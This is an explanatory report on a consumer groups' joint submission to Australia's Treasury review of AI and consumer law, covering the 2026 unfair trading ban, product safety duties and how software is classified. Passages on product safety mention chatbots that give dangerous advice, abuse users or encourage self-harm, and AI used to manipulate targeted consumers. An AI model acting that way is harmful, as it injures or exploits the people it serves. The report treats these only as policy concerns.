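# CHOICE's submission to the Australian Treasury's review of AI and consumer law

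## The consumer law, the review and the joint submission

In October 2024 the federal Treasury asked the public whether the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), the national consumer protection law, was adequate for goods and services that contain artificial intelligence. The consumer group CHOICE and five partner organisations responded with a joint submission, CHOICE's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024). It makes ten recommendations, the first of which is a general ban on unfair trading practices. Treasury concluded a year later that the law was broadly adequate and suggested a few clarifications. Parliament passed a ban on unfair trading on 2 July 2026 through a separate process. The ban starts on 1 July 2027, according to Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026).

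### How the law protects consumers

The Australian Consumer Law (ACL) is Schedule 2 to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. It applies in the same form in every state and territory and in almost every industry. Financial products have matching rules in a separate statute. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces the ACL nationally, alongside state and territory agencies. Some provisions set broad standards of conduct and others forbid particular acts. Because Parliament wrote the law in technology-neutral terms, a business that uses AI has the same duties as one that does not.

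The best-known provision, section 18, forbids businesses to mislead or deceive. Even an honest and careful business breaks the law if the overall impression it gives is misleading. Leaving out a fact can also be misleading if a customer could reasonably expect to be told it. The review's final report, Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025), applies this to a shop's chatbot that recommends appliances from the shop's own range. The shop does not necessarily mislead customers if the bot fails to mention a rival's lower price, but it may if it lets them believe that the bot compares prices everywhere. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* describes a real dispute of this kind. The regulator alleges that Microsoft, after adding its AI assistant Copilot to Microsoft 365, told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept it at a higher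 price or cancel, without disclosing a third option.

Unconscionable conduct is behaviour that goes against good conscience, and the legal threshold is high. Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), the discussion paper that opened the review, warns that unfairness alone is not enough. It gives no AI example, but a plausible one would be a sales bot that picks out confused callers and presses them until they sign. Many unfair practices fall short of unconscionable conduct, and the joint submission's first recommendation is aimed at these.

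The rules on unfair contract terms apply to standard form contracts, the kind that a customer can only take or leave. A term is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations;
- the party who benefits does not reasonably need it to protect a legitimate interest;
- it would cause the other party detriment.

An unfair term is void, and a court can also impose penalties. A common example of a term that may be unfair is a supplier's disclaimer of all liability for what its AI product does. Another possible example, which arts organisations raised during the review, is a term that lets a company train AI models on creators' work.

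The consumer guarantees are minimum standards that apply to a purchase whatever the contract says. Goods must be of acceptable quality and fit for any purpose the buyer disclosed. Services must be provided with due care and skill, and within a reasonable time. Treasury uses the example of a voice-controlled vacuum cleaner that fails to turn and hits the furniture. The owner is entitled to at least a repair, and Treasury notes that she doesn't have to work out which part of the machine or its software went wrong. She can choose a refund or a replacement if the failure is major, but the business chooses the remedy if it is minor.

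Manufacturers' liability for safety defects covers the damage that a product does. A product has a safety defect if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. If the vacuum cleaner knocks a vase off a table and the owner sues the manufacturer for the cost under these provisions, she must prove both that the machine had a safety defect and that the defect caused the breakage. Treasury observed that one way to do this would be to show that the manufacturer knowingly trained the system on data unlike the conditions in an ordinary home, but the owner has no access to the training data.

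### The review

In its 2024–25 budget, the government set aside $39.9 million over five years for AI policy, including work to clarify existing laws. Other departments examined health regulation and copyright. Treasury reviewed consumer law because respondents to a 2023 consultation by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had raised doubts about how the ACL would apply to AI. Treasury opened its consultation on 15 October 2024 with *Albanese Government opens consultation on review of artificial intelligence* (2024) and closed it on 12 November.

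The discussion paper contained nine main questions in three groups. Four were about risk: how well the ACL is adapted to AI, whether it protects buyers of AI products as fully as other buyers, whether it affects the choices of AI suppliers differently, and whether AI reveals gaps in the law. Two were about whether the law's application to AI was uncertain and what might fix that. Three were about remedies, including the barriers consumers face and how liability is split between manufacturers and suppliers. The paper ended with two open questions, one about other issues and one about lessons from abroad.

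Treasury singled out three properties that some AI systems have and that could raise the risk to consumers:

- **Adaptability.** A system that learns from data can change its behaviour over time, where simpler software follows rules that a programmer fixed in advance.
- **Autonomy.** A system can make decisions with no human involved at any stage, if its developer built it that way.
- **Opacity.** Even specialists have a limited understanding of why the most advanced models produce the outputs they do.

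Together these make a product harder to control, so the consumer may end up with something the manufacturer or supplier did not intend. This matters because the ACL regulates the relationship between those three parties. But the same paper cautioned that AI products do not automatically require changes to the ACL, which courts and regulators had already applied to many technologies newer than the law. Anyone arguing for reform therefore had to show that AI was different in a way the existing rules could not cover.

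Treasury excluded from the start the fundamental principles behind the consumer laws and the mirror provisions for financial products in the Australian Securities and Investments Commission Act 2001 (the ASIC Act). The final report also excluded new guarantees for software in general, safety standards for a wider range of services, and any detailed look at the burden of proof on consumers. All three relate to things the consumer groups wanted. Treasury was already consulting separately on two further reforms, the ban on unfair trading practices and penalties for businesses that ignore the consumer guarantees.

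Treasury received 53 submissions and held two roundtables with interested parties. Its final report, published on 3 October 2025, concluded that the ACL, together with other laws, is broadly capable of adapting to AI. The minister responsible, Andrew Leigh, spoke of "only minor tweaks" in Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025).

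The final report relies considerably on the balance of opinion among respondents. Treasury refers to "most stakeholders" and "a small number" but gives no tally, so readers have to go through the submissions to count how many of the 53 respondents shared the consumer groups' worries. Even that count would be a limited measure of opinion, because a business and a body that speaks for thousands of consumers each send in one submission.

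### Who wrote the joint submission

The submission is from all six organisations, though CHOICE published it and is named first. Every page has the footer "Joint consumer submission", and Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission to Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024) lists it as a joint response that the centre co-signed. The joint submission is dated 19 November 2024, a week after the consultation closed.

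CHOICE is a member-funded, not-for-profit group that tests products, publishes journalism and campaigns for consumers. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) is the national peak body for users of phone and internet services, and the Consumer Policy Research Centre is a think-tank. The other three signatories do legal work: the Financial Rights Legal Centre advises people on debt and insurance, the Justice and Equity Centre specialises in test cases for marginalised communities, and the Consumer Action Law Centre, in Melbourne, gives Victorians legal advice and financial counselling. So the signatories include lawyers and counsellors who see what happens when people try to use the ACL, and the submission focuses more on the difficulty of getting a remedy than on how AI works.

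### The survey

The submission opens with figures from an online survey that CHOICE designed and analysed itself. Between 16 January and 5 February 2024, 1,058 Australian households responded. CHOICE set quotas for age, gender and location, and weighted the answers to match the 2021 census. These were the results:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Businesses should have to ensure that their AI system is fair and safe before releasing it | 78% |
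| Businesses should let customers speak to a person if they are unhappy with a decision made by AI | 80% |
| Processes should be in place to prevent chatbots from promoting harmful content | 75% |
| The government should have an independent third party assess the risks of AI products before release | 69% |

Majorities of this size are decent evidence that Australians want safeguards on AI, but weaker evidence for any particular law. As CHOICE reports them, the statements mention no drawback, such as a higher price or a later release, and it is easy to agree that products should be safe. The survey also could not measure how often AI harms consumers, or whether the ACL fails those it harms. Respondents who had never heard of the consumer guarantees may have wanted protections that the law already gives them.

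The ten recommendations also match the survey only loosely. None calls for independent assessment before release. They come closer to addressing respondents' wish to speak to a person, because CHOICE expected a ban on unfair trading to cover businesses that force customers to use an AI chatbot for service. CHOICE had run the survey eight months before the discussion paper came out, and had already quoted it in a submission on a different proposal, mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI.

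### AI and the gaps the law already had

The case for reform rests more on an argument about the law than on the survey. Consumer advocates had complained for years about certain weaknesses in the ACL. It had no general ban on conduct that is unfair without being misleading or unconscionable, and no general duty to supply only safe products. The guarantees differ for goods and for services, and regulators cannot take a business to court simply for failing to honour them. The six groups argue that AI makes each weakness matter more because AI systems are autonomous, adaptable, opaque and scalable. Treasury's list does not include scalability, which means that software can size up everyone who opens an app, while a salesman can size up only one customer at a time.

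Personalised pricing is the submission's clearest example. CHOICE found in 2020 that the dating app Tinder was charging Australians different prices for the same service, with older users paying more. Tinder later agreed with European authorities to stop setting personalised prices by age. Whether an undisclosed personalised price is misleading depends on what the customer could reasonably expect to be told, and it would be hard to argue that it is unconscionable. A ban on unfair trading would give a regulator a firmer legal basis for action. The submission analyses virtual assistants, customer-service chatbots, recommender systems, targeted advertising and voice-cloning scams in the same way.

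The six groups accepted that the ACL already covers false claims about what an AI product can do, and probably bad recommendations from a virtual assistant. For those cases they wanted enforcement and the funding for it. Their view is closer to Treasury's than the two conclusions suggest. Both thought that the ACL applies to AI, and that most of its difficulties with AI existed before AI and extend beyond it. But the consumer groups thought that if AI makes an old gap worse, the gap should be closed for everyone. Treasury remarks several times that a problem is "not unique" to AI, and more often than not treats this as a reason to leave the law as it is or leave the matter to another process.

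The submission is weakest in its evidence of scale. Most of its examples describe what AI could do to consumers, and several of the documented cases come from overseas. CHOICE concedes that nobody has measured how common AI-based goods and services are in Australia, which is partly why the groups wanted the ACCC to do a market study. This lack of evidence weakened their case in a review where Treasury repeatedly asked for evidence that the existing rules had failed.

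Two of the ten recommendations would create new general rules: the ban on unfair trading practices and a general safety provision, which is a duty to supply only safe products. Two deal with software, through a review of the terms "good", "service" and "supplier" and new guarantees written for software. Three would strengthen enforcement by giving the ACCC more resources, letting it seek penalties when businesses ignore the consumer guarantees, and setting up a digital ombuds scheme to settle disputes without a court. The other three call for the market study, regular reviews of the ACL, and matching changes to other consumer laws such as the ASIC Act.

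Little of this was new, as CHOICE had already made two more ambitious submissions on AI to the industry department under its own name. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) called for a dedicated AI law covering the whole economy, an AI Commissioner to enforce it, a ban on unfair trading, a general safety provision and a digital ombudsman. *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) repeated all five proposals on 4 October. Six weeks later, the recommendations in CHOICE's joint submission to Treasury included the last three but left out the AI law and the commissioner. The government had already announced in October 2024 that it would ban unfair trading practices.

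## A general ban on unfair trading practices

A business can treat a customer unfairly without breaking the rules on misleading conduct, unconscionable conduct or contract terms. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament, quotes Treasury's example of a seller who harms the buyer by leaving out a fact that matters to the purchase. This omission may not breach any section of the ACL.

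Much of the conduct in this gap happens online. Dark patterns are design features of a website or app that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box or a countdown clock beside the price. Everything on the page can be true, which makes it hard to prove that the page misled anyone. The Australian Treasury's *Protecting consumers from unfair trading practices* (2025) cites a 2024 sweep in which consumer agencies from 26 countries found at least one dark pattern at 75.7% of the 642 subscription traders they checked. Yet only 10% of respondents to the 2023 Australian Consumer Survey thought that an online provider had manipulated their choices. The two figures measure different things, but the second may be low partly because people don't notice when manipulation works.

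Several of the AI practices in the joint submission fall into the same gap. A recommender system, the software that decides which products or posts a person sees first, can favour the platform's own goods without any false statement. On targeted advertising, CHOICE and its partners cited a 2023 warning from the Norwegian Consumer Council that companies can use generative AI to automatically write and illustrate advertisements designed to manipulate people with particular traits. In the Tinder case, older users could see their own price but not the lower price younger users paid.

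Air Canada's customer-service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounts. In Australia, the law on misleading conduct would probably cover the same mistake. It is harder to find a rule against a company making a chatbot the only route to customer service if the bot's answers are accurate but useless.

### The request and the review's answer

Recommendation 1 was that the ban should apply across the economy, to reduce gaps between industries, and be broad enough to cover future practices as well as current ones, including those that use AI. A comprehensive range of penalties and remedies should back it. The six groups wanted the ban to cover product design, pricing and what happens after a sale, as well as marketing. They said it should stop businesses from using AI to set discriminatory or unfair prices, and from forcing customers to go through a chatbot to reach customer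 service.

Treasury treated the ban as a separate reform that would apply equally to AI and to everything else. None of the review's six findings concerns the ban, but Treasury's final report relies on it when discussing advertising. Some respondents had pointed out that misleading conduct is easier to prove when a business states something false than when it influences how a person decides or feels about a brand. Treasury accepted that this could make subtle, personally targeted AI advertising harder to challenge, but left the burden of proof unchanged. It concluded that the standards for advertisers were "uniform and unambiguous", citing both existing law and the promised ban, which Parliament had not yet passed.

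The final report's comparison with other countries has a similar weakness. Treasury found that Australians had protections similar to, and in some cases better than, those in the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom (UK). Two months later, in its paper on unfair trading, Treasury noted that the EU and the UK already had general bans on the practice, although those bans overlap with rules that Australia also has.

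### From announcement to Act

The government had announced the ban on 16 October 2024, nearly five weeks before the date on the joint submission, and the six groups called it the government's "announced prohibition". The ban's passage is therefore no evidence that their submission on AI changed the government's mind. A 2017 review of the ACL had already found considerable interest in such a ban, and in 2020 the federal, state and territory consumer ministers agreed to assess the options. If CHOICE influenced the outcome, it more likely did so through that process, in which it made a separate submission with other consumer groups.

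Treasury consulted twice on the options, in 2023 and 2024, and in December 2025 recommended a general ban and specific rules on hidden fees and subscriptions. It published a draft of the bill on 9 February 2026 and allowed two weeks for comment. The government introduced the bill on 1 April. The House of Representatives passed it on 14 May, according to Parliament of Australia's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), and a Senate committee began an inquiry the same day. The competition and consumer committee of the Law Council of Australia, the country's main legal body, complained in its *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) that this left too little time for consultation. Both houses had passed the bill without amendment by 2 July, according to Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026). The new law applies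 to conduct from 1 July 2027, even if the sale took place earlier.

### The test in section 28B

The 2026 Act adds a new section 28B to the ACL. A business breaks it if, in connection with supplying or offering goods or services to a consumer, its conduct meets both of these conditions:

- it manipulates the consumer, or unreasonably distorts the environment in which she makes a decision, or is likely to do either;
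- it causes her detriment, financial or otherwise, or is likely to.

In the explanatory memorandum, the official guide to the bill, the government defines manipulation as "wrongful interference" that changes what a consumer does, against her interests. It can exploit common biases, for example by creating a false sense of urgency. *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime*, by Thompson, Hick and colleagues, points out that a regulator need not prove dishonesty or intent. The exposure draft had covered only "unreasonable" manipulation, but the government dropped "unreasonable" before introducing the bill. Hunter and Ta (2026) conclude in *‘Don’t be a jerk laws’ introduced into Parliament* that this widened the ban.

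Distortion must still be unreasonable to fall under the ban. A business distorts the environment in which a consumer makes decisions if it draws her into a purchase she would otherwise have been unlikely to make, or obstructs a decision she has already made, such as asking for a refund. Overwhelming her with confusing information could count as distortion.

Detriment includes wasted time, frustration and reduced choice. Because likely detriment is sufficient, the ACCC can act before anyone has lost money.

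Section 28B also lists four kinds of conduct that may be unfair, depending on the circumstances. The first is impeding consumers who try to use their legal rights or seek a remedy. The second is failing to disclose material information, and the third is disclosing it in a way that is unclear, late or overwhelming. The fourth is creating an environment, including through the design of a digital interface, that puts unreasonable pressure on a consumer's decision or obstructs it. Neither the test nor these examples mention AI, algorithms or personalised prices. The Parliamentary Library confirms that the bill contains no express ban on personalised pricing and no duty to disclose it.

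The maximum penalty for a company is $100 million or three times the benefit it gained from the breach, whichever is greater. If a court cannot work out the benefit, it uses 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach period instead. An individual faces up to $2.5 million. Courts can also disqualify a person from managing companies or order a business to publicise its breach, and the regulator can issue infringement notices.

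The specific rules are less open to dispute. A seller that displays a base price must show any separate transaction charge, such as a delivery fee, close to that price. A company that sells subscriptions must disclose the main terms before the customer signs up and provide a straightforward way to cancel, which must be available online if the customer subscribed online. These rules apply to an AI service sold by monthly subscription as they do to a gym.

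### Objections from business

Business groups complained most about vagueness. The Australian Industry Group, which represents employers, supported the aim but feared that courts would later condemn ordinary techniques, such as messages that urge customers to hurry. It wanted the ban to cover only material financial loss. *Unfair Trading Practices Bill 2026*, from the marketing industry body ADMA, argues that "dark patterns" is not defined clearly enough to separate persuasion from manipulation. The law firm Allens (2026) noted that the exposure draft gave no factors for deciding what was unreasonable.

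The government kept the wide definition of detriment. It replied mainly in the explanatory memorandum, saying that the ban was not meant to catch "legitimate, reasonable or generally accepted" sales practices. A shop that truthfully shows how much stock is left should therefore be at little risk. But courts will have to decide what "generally accepted" means. It cannot simply mean common, because so many traders in the 2024 sweep used dark patterns. The government also gave businesses a year to prepare and the ACCC money for guidance. The minister must arrange a review within two years of the start date.

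The Law Council's committee argued that the ACL already dealt with the practices Treasury had identified, and that guidance would be a better response where several of them combined. This is fairly convincing for hidden fees, since the ACCC had already obtained penalties for them under the old rules, but less so for a company that wears its customers down without creating a false impression.

### Two cases: a chatbot and a price

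Suppose a shop sells a washing machine that breaks down, and accepts complaints only through a chatbot. The chatbot answers questions about delivery but cannot lodge a claim or transfer the owner to staff, so she gives up after three evenings.

The ban covers conduct "in connection with" a supply, and the government intended that phrase to include conduct after a sale, according to DLA Piper's *Australia introduces new unfair trading practices laws, expanded drip pricing protections* (2026). The shop has obstructed a decision to seek a refund, which is the government's own example of distortion. If the owner was legally entitled to a remedy, the shop has also impeded her in seeking it, as in the first listed example. Her three wasted evenings count as detriment. The shop's best defence would be that the obstruction was not unreasonable, perhaps because the bot had failed in an unusual way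 and staff soon fixed it. This defence would be hard to maintain if the shop's records showed hundreds of customers giving up at the same point.

Under the general ban, businesses may not obstruct customers, but they do not have to let them speak to a person. This is narrower than the access to a person that some respondents to CHOICE's survey wanted. Treasury had considered specific rules on access to customer service, but rejected them because mandatory forms of support could be a significant burden on business. It left unfair conduct after a sale to the general ban. A shop whose bot arranges refunds quickly therefore does not need a telephone line.

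Suppose a dating app uses an AI model to estimate how much each user is willing to pay. The app offers a 45-year-old a subscription for $40 a month and a 25-year-old the same subscription for $20, and tells neither about the difference. The older user sees the price they will be charged and accepts it.

She can probably show detriment, although the company might reply that a single price for everyone would have been more than $20. Manipulation is harder to show, because a high price does not in itself interfere with how she decides. Her best argument is that the company failed to disclose material information, which is another of the listed examples, and that she would have refused or looked elsewhere if she had known. The company would answer that sellers do not normally have to tell one customer what another pays. It is an open question whether using personal data and a model makes the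 price difference material. Even if it does, a listed example is only conduct that *may* be unfair.

The case against the app would be stronger if it also used the model to find impulsive users and showed them a false deadline, because the regulator could then point to pressure as well as the price. Without those facts, the chatbot fits the test much more easily than the app does. No court has decided either question, and none can apply section 28B to conduct before July 2027.

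Treasury considered and rejected a specific rule on "dynamic pricing", by which it meant prices that rise during a purchase in response to factors such as demand. Most respondents, including the ACCC, opposed a rule, arguing that the practice was not occurring in Australia and that existing law would cover the harm. Those arguments do not settle what to do about prices based on personal data, which CHOICE had documented in Australia. The Consumer Policy Research Centre, one of CHOICE's partners, later asked the government to add obligations on personalised and dynamic pricing, or at least to say when it would consider them. The bill contained no such obligations.

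### How far the ban reaches

The Act meets the condition on penalties most clearly. The Law Council's committee had wanted breaches of the general ban to lead to measures such as injunctions and undertakings, but not fines. Parliament instead applied the ACL's highest maximum penalties.

The ban is also broad, with a test that applies online and offline and an open list of examples. But it forbids manipulation and distortion that cause detriment, which is narrower than forbidding unfairness. A price can be discriminatory, or a product badly designed, without interfering with anyone's decision. Consumer groups saw this in the exposure draft. The Justice and Equity Centre, another of CHOICE's partners, objects in its *Submission from consumer advocates on Treasury’s consultation on unfair trading practices* (2026) that the draft had no general ban on unfair trading and too many exceptions.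 The joint response it supported also complained that the draft focused too much on the sales process and too little on problems afterwards.

The government's explanation of "in connection with" partly addresses the complaint about problems after a sale, but the government did not add the plain prohibition on unfair practices that the groups wanted. Even so, the Consumer Policy Research Centre's *An Unfair Trading Prohibition means Australians will not be tricked or trapped* welcomes the bill as introduced and compares it with laws in Britain, Europe, the United States and Singapore.

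The Act's biggest shortfall is that its general ban is not economy-wide. The ban does not apply if the customer is a company or is buying in the course of running a business. Treasury's final report gives the example of a small business that pays $1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf chatbot and is protected by the consumer guarantees. The general ban would not protect that business if the supplier had manipulated it into signing up, although the subscription rules might.

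In June 2026, the Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading practices protections for small businesses* proposed extending the ban to any business with fewer than 100 employees or less than $10 million in annual turnover when it buys as a consumer does. Such a purchase generally costs no more than $100,000 or is of a kind that households make. Treasury also asked whether to regulate dealings between businesses more widely, such as a supermarket's treatment of its suppliers, and opinion on that is more divided. The consultation closed on 10 July. Thompson and colleagues reported that the government hoped to introduce further legislation later in 2026.

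Financial services are the other large exclusion. The six groups had foreseen this problem and, in recommendation 10, asked the government to extend relevant changes in the ACL to other consumer laws, including the ASIC Act. Their main example was insurance, where companies were already using AI to identify complaints and signs of vulnerability in conversations with customers, and to help with investigations and claims. The groups feared this would lead to misidentification and discrimination, particularly because there were already concerns that insurers investigated too many people from non-Anglo-Celtic backgrounds. They did not know whether any insurer used AI in underwriting, the decision about whom to cover and on what terms.

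Their evidence that insurers used AI was clearer than their evidence that AI had harmed policyholders. But the argument for matching rules does not depend on how common the harm is, since a policyholder can face the same obstructive chatbot as a shop's customer. The Australian Banking Association and the Insurance Council of Australia warned against duplicating the many rules that already govern their members.

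The AI review could not settle whether the ban should extend to financial services, because Treasury had placed the ASIC Act outside its scope. In the June 2026 paper, Treasury put off any change to financial services law until the federal government and the states had agreed on options for the ACL. According to Treasury, the government said on 2 July only that it was working with the states and the financial regulator to "explore further alignment". Unless Parliament acts before July 2027, the ban will cover a shop that traps customers in a useless chatbot, but not an insurer that does the same.

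## Unsafe products, software and the line between goods and services

The ban on unfair trading governs how a business treats its customers. A business can treat customers fairly and still sell them something dangerous, which the ACL addresses through separate product safety rules.

### How product safety works now

The federal minister for consumer affairs can make a mandatory safety standard for a type of product, specifying its design, its contents, the tests it must pass and the warnings that come with it. The minister can also ban a product, and can order a recall if the product will or may injure someone, even without an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppliers can also recall products voluntarily, but must notify the minister within two days.

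These powers work product by product, so a manufacturer does not break the safety rules by selling a dangerous product if the minister has not acted on that type of product. The buyer may have a remedy under the consumer guarantees, and an injured person can sue the manufacturer over a safety defect, but both remedies are available only after the sale and usually after the harm. When Treasury opened its review, there was no safety standard for AI consumer goods.

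A general safety provision would impose a safety duty from the outset. The joint submission's model was the United Kingdom's General Product Safety Regulations 2005, which impose safety obligations on producers and distributors. Under those regulations, a product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risk compatible with its use. Breaches can lead to criminal sanctions.

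Under the UK model, the authorities could act against a producer for selling a robot lawnmower that does not stop when a child runs in front of it, even if there were no standard for robot lawnmowers and no child had been hurt. In Australia, the minister could ban or recall the mower, but the manufacturer would not have broken any safety rule by selling it.

### What the consumer groups asked for

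In Recommendation 2, CHOICE and its partners called for a general safety provision with a clear definition of "safe" that captures AI-related problems. The provision would apply to the whole AI supply chain and carry a comprehensive range of penalties and remedies. Their examples included an autonomous appliance that injures its user and a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or abuses its user.

The UK model suits appliances better than chatbots. The submission itself cites a 2021 study by the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards, which found that the regulations do not explicitly include or exclude software. This made it unclear how they applied to software that an owner installs after buying a product, to a manufacturer's failure to provide updates, or to a product that changes through updates or self-learning. Copying the UK rules unchanged would have brought the same problem to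 Australia.

Australia's product safety rules cover only consumer goods and a few related services, such as installation and repair. If a chatbot is any other kind of service, a general duty added to those rules would not cover it, even with a better definition of "safe". The second recommendation therefore depended partly on the fourth, which asked the government to review what counts as a "good" or a "service".

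### The review's answer on safety

Treasury's final report does not discuss a general safety provision, even to reject it. In its comparison with other countries, Treasury describes the UK duty and then calls British product safety law "substantially similar" to Australia's. This is fair of compensation after an injury, but it overlooks the duty that applies before anyone is hurt, which the consumer groups wanted Australia to adopt.

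Treasury considered psychological harm at some length because several respondents had raised it. The Competition and Consumer Act's definition of personal injury excludes impairment of a person's mental condition unless it is a recognised psychiatric illness. Clinical depression caused by a chatbot may therefore legally count as a personal injury, but a month of fear and sleeplessness probably does not.

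Digital Rights Watch's *Review of AI and Australian Consumer Law 2024* (2024), a submission from a charity that campaigns on privacy and other online rights, proposes extending the term "safety defect" to psychological injury. Its example is a chatbot or character avatar that encourages a user to self-harm. Treasury replied that the law might already allow such claims. Courts have interpreted "loss or damage" broadly elsewhere in the ACL, and the legal scholar Michael Guihot argued in 2014 that the safety defect provisions could cover mental harm short of a psychiatric illness. But Treasury acknowledged that nobody had yet applied those provisions to psychological harm. The first person to bring such a claim would have to pay to test Guihot's argument while unwell.

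Treasury gave a similar answer on recalls, saying that none in Australia had been based on a risk of psychological injury, though one might be possible in future. It added that compulsory recalls take a lot of resources and would probably suit only the most serious cases. Regulators, or anyone affected, can also ask a court for an injunction, but only against conduct that would breach the ACL, and a risk to someone's wellbeing is not necessarily a breach. A general safety provision would have changed this by making the supply of an unsafe product a breach in itself.

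Treasury also decided against a mandatory standard for AI products. Most respondents opposed one, and Treasury found no evidence that one was needed yet. It noted that amendments in 2024 had made it easier to adopt overseas standards, so the government could act if problems emerged. The Law Council of Australia was more favourable, though it presented standards as only one option. It pointed to people who use connected devices to abuse a partner or former partner, and suggested that a standard could require such devices to have a local control that overrides remote activation, a much more concrete proposal than most in the review.

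### Why the label matters

The ACL treats "goods" and "services" as mutually exclusive. When a business supplies both together, a court has to characterise the transaction as a whole, and the customer cannot claim for a faulty good and a faulty service in the same purchase. The result affects most of the protections that matter for AI:

| Protection | Goods | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Main quality guarantee | Acceptable quality, which includes safety | Due care and skill |
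| Fitness for a disclosed purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory safety standards | Consumer goods | Only services related to consumer goods, such as installation or repair |
| Compulsory recall | Consumer goods | No |
| Manufacturer's liability for safety defects | Yes | No |

Acceptable quality depends on the product itself, while due care and skill depends on how the supplier did the work. A customer who buys a service may therefore need to know more about what happened inside the business. Treasury's discussion paper noted that it was untested how well a supplier must understand its AI system to provide a service with due care and skill.

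Software is a good under the ACL. Before the ACL, it counted as one only if it came on something physical, such as a CD-ROM. In the leading case, *ACCC v Valve Corporation (No 3)*, the Federal Court confirmed in 2016 that software supplied over the internet is a good. Valve is the American company behind the online game store Steam. But other things bundled with software, such as music or other data that a computer does not execute, may not be goods. Treasury concluded that classifying a digital product could mean examining each of its components, which many consumers and businesses cannot do.

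A security camera that stores its footage in the cloud combines a good (the camera) with a service (the storage), but Treasury thought a court would most likely treat the whole package as a good. This would help an owner whose camera works but whose footage disappears, because she could argue that the package was not of acceptable quality. If she had bought the storage separately, she would probably have to rely on the guarantees for services.

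A chatbot that people use through a website is harder to classify. The program is software, but it stays on the company's computers and the customer gets only the answers. In its glossary, Treasury uses an online customer-service chatbot as its example of an AI-enabled *service*. Yet its discussion of psychological harm, where chatbots were the main concern, relies on provisions that apply only to goods, without addressing whether chatbots are goods.

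### Definitions and software guarantees

Besides the review of "good", "service" and "supplier", recommendation 4 included more guidance from regulators on other concepts, such as what counts as a major failure. The consumer groups got much of what they wanted on this recommendation. Treasury found first that the ACL's principles are generally well adapted to AI, but in its second finding it accepted that uncertainty about goods and services was a barrier to applying the law to new technology. It suggested adding to the ACL's express list of goods, perhaps by including "digital products", and updating official guidance, which still relied mostly on examples of traditional products.

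The effect of this change would depend on how Parliament defines a digital product. If the term covered only downloaded software, the change would mostly confirm the *Valve* decision. If it also covered online chatbots, they would become subject to recalls, safety standards and liability for safety defects. In that case, the change, which Treasury presented as a clarification, could advance the consumer groups' second recommendation more than anything else in the final report.

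The six groups were concerned about the term "supplier" because several businesses might be involved in one AI product, and they thought a consumer should have to deal with only one of them. Treasury answered that the guarantees already let consumers go to the business that sold them the product. In its third finding, it proposed clarifying "manufacturer" instead. The ACL's definition includes anyone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods", which is easier to apply to a caravan than to a language model that one company trains and another adapts with its own data. Adding the makers of digital products to the definition would establish that software has a manufacturer, but not necessarily which of those two companies it is.

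The fourth finding deals with manufacturers' defences. A manufacturer is not liable if the safety defect did not exist when it supplied the product. This made sense when manufacturers lost control of their products at that point, but the maker of a smart fridge can make it unsafe with an update a year later. Treasury suggested that the defence might instead depend on when the manufacturer gives up control. This would be an improvement, and it would address one of the problems the UK study found.

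Treasury left unchanged a second defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time of supply was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Some respondents feared that AI companies would use this defence whenever a model produced an output they had not predicted. Treasury thought the defence was too hard to establish for that. Whether it succeeds depends largely on what a court regards as the defect. Perhaps nobody foresaw a particular piece of dangerous advice, but developers have known for years that language models sometimes give such advice.

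The software guarantees in recommendation 5 would have included a duty to provide security and other updates. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended software guarantees in its 2021 inquiry into the right to repair. Digital Rights Watch suggested at least three years of updates and a guarantee that digital goods would work with other products as expected. The ACL guarantees that spare parts and repair facilities will be available for a reasonable time, unless the seller warns the buyer otherwise. None of its guarantees expressly mentions updates.

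Although software guarantees were outside the review's scope, Treasury's final report includes the view of "consumer advocates" that people need updates and other protections for their products to remain fit for purpose. The wording is almost the same as in the joint submission. Treasury did not dispute the point, but referred readers to the Cyber Security Act 2024.

Digital Rights Watch also wanted a new legal category of "digital goods". A robot vacuum cleaner is a physical product, but its software keeps changing and its manufacturer may be able to switch it off remotely, so Digital Rights Watch argued that the guarantees of acceptable quality and of due care and skill should both apply. The UK has had a separate category of "digital content" since the 2010s. Treasury objected that courts would have to choose between three categories instead of two, and that mixed products had caused particular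 difficulty in the UK. It would support such a structural change only if the existing law were "demonstrably deficient", and it found no evidence that it was.

The objection is strong if the new category is simply added alongside goods and services. It is weaker against CHOICE's version, which would give the owner of a mixed product both kinds of guarantee, so she would lose less if a court misclassified it. But someone would still have to decide whether a car or a washing machine with an app is a digital good.

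### Do broad principles age better than detailed rules?

Most of these answers reflect Treasury's preference for general principles over detailed rules. Treasury accepted that detailed rules can be clearer for a time, but said they leave gaps when the market changes, while a principle such as "acceptable quality" can cover new products. It expected the remaining uncertainty to shrink as courts decided cases and consumers learned what to expect from AI.

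Business groups agreed. In its *Treasury Review* (2024), the Australian Retailers Association, which represents more than 120,000 shops and online stores, described the ACL as largely fit for purpose and asked the government to postpone major changes until other reforms are finished. It also asked for a definition of "artificial intelligence" in the ACL, which is an odd request from a supporter of technology-neutral law.

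The Law Council's members disagreed. Some thought the ACL was already proving unsuited to the risks of AI. The council's competition and consumer committee thought the existing principles were adequate, and that people who found them hard to apply needed education. The committee's side could cite successful cases against companies whose algorithms had produced misleading results.

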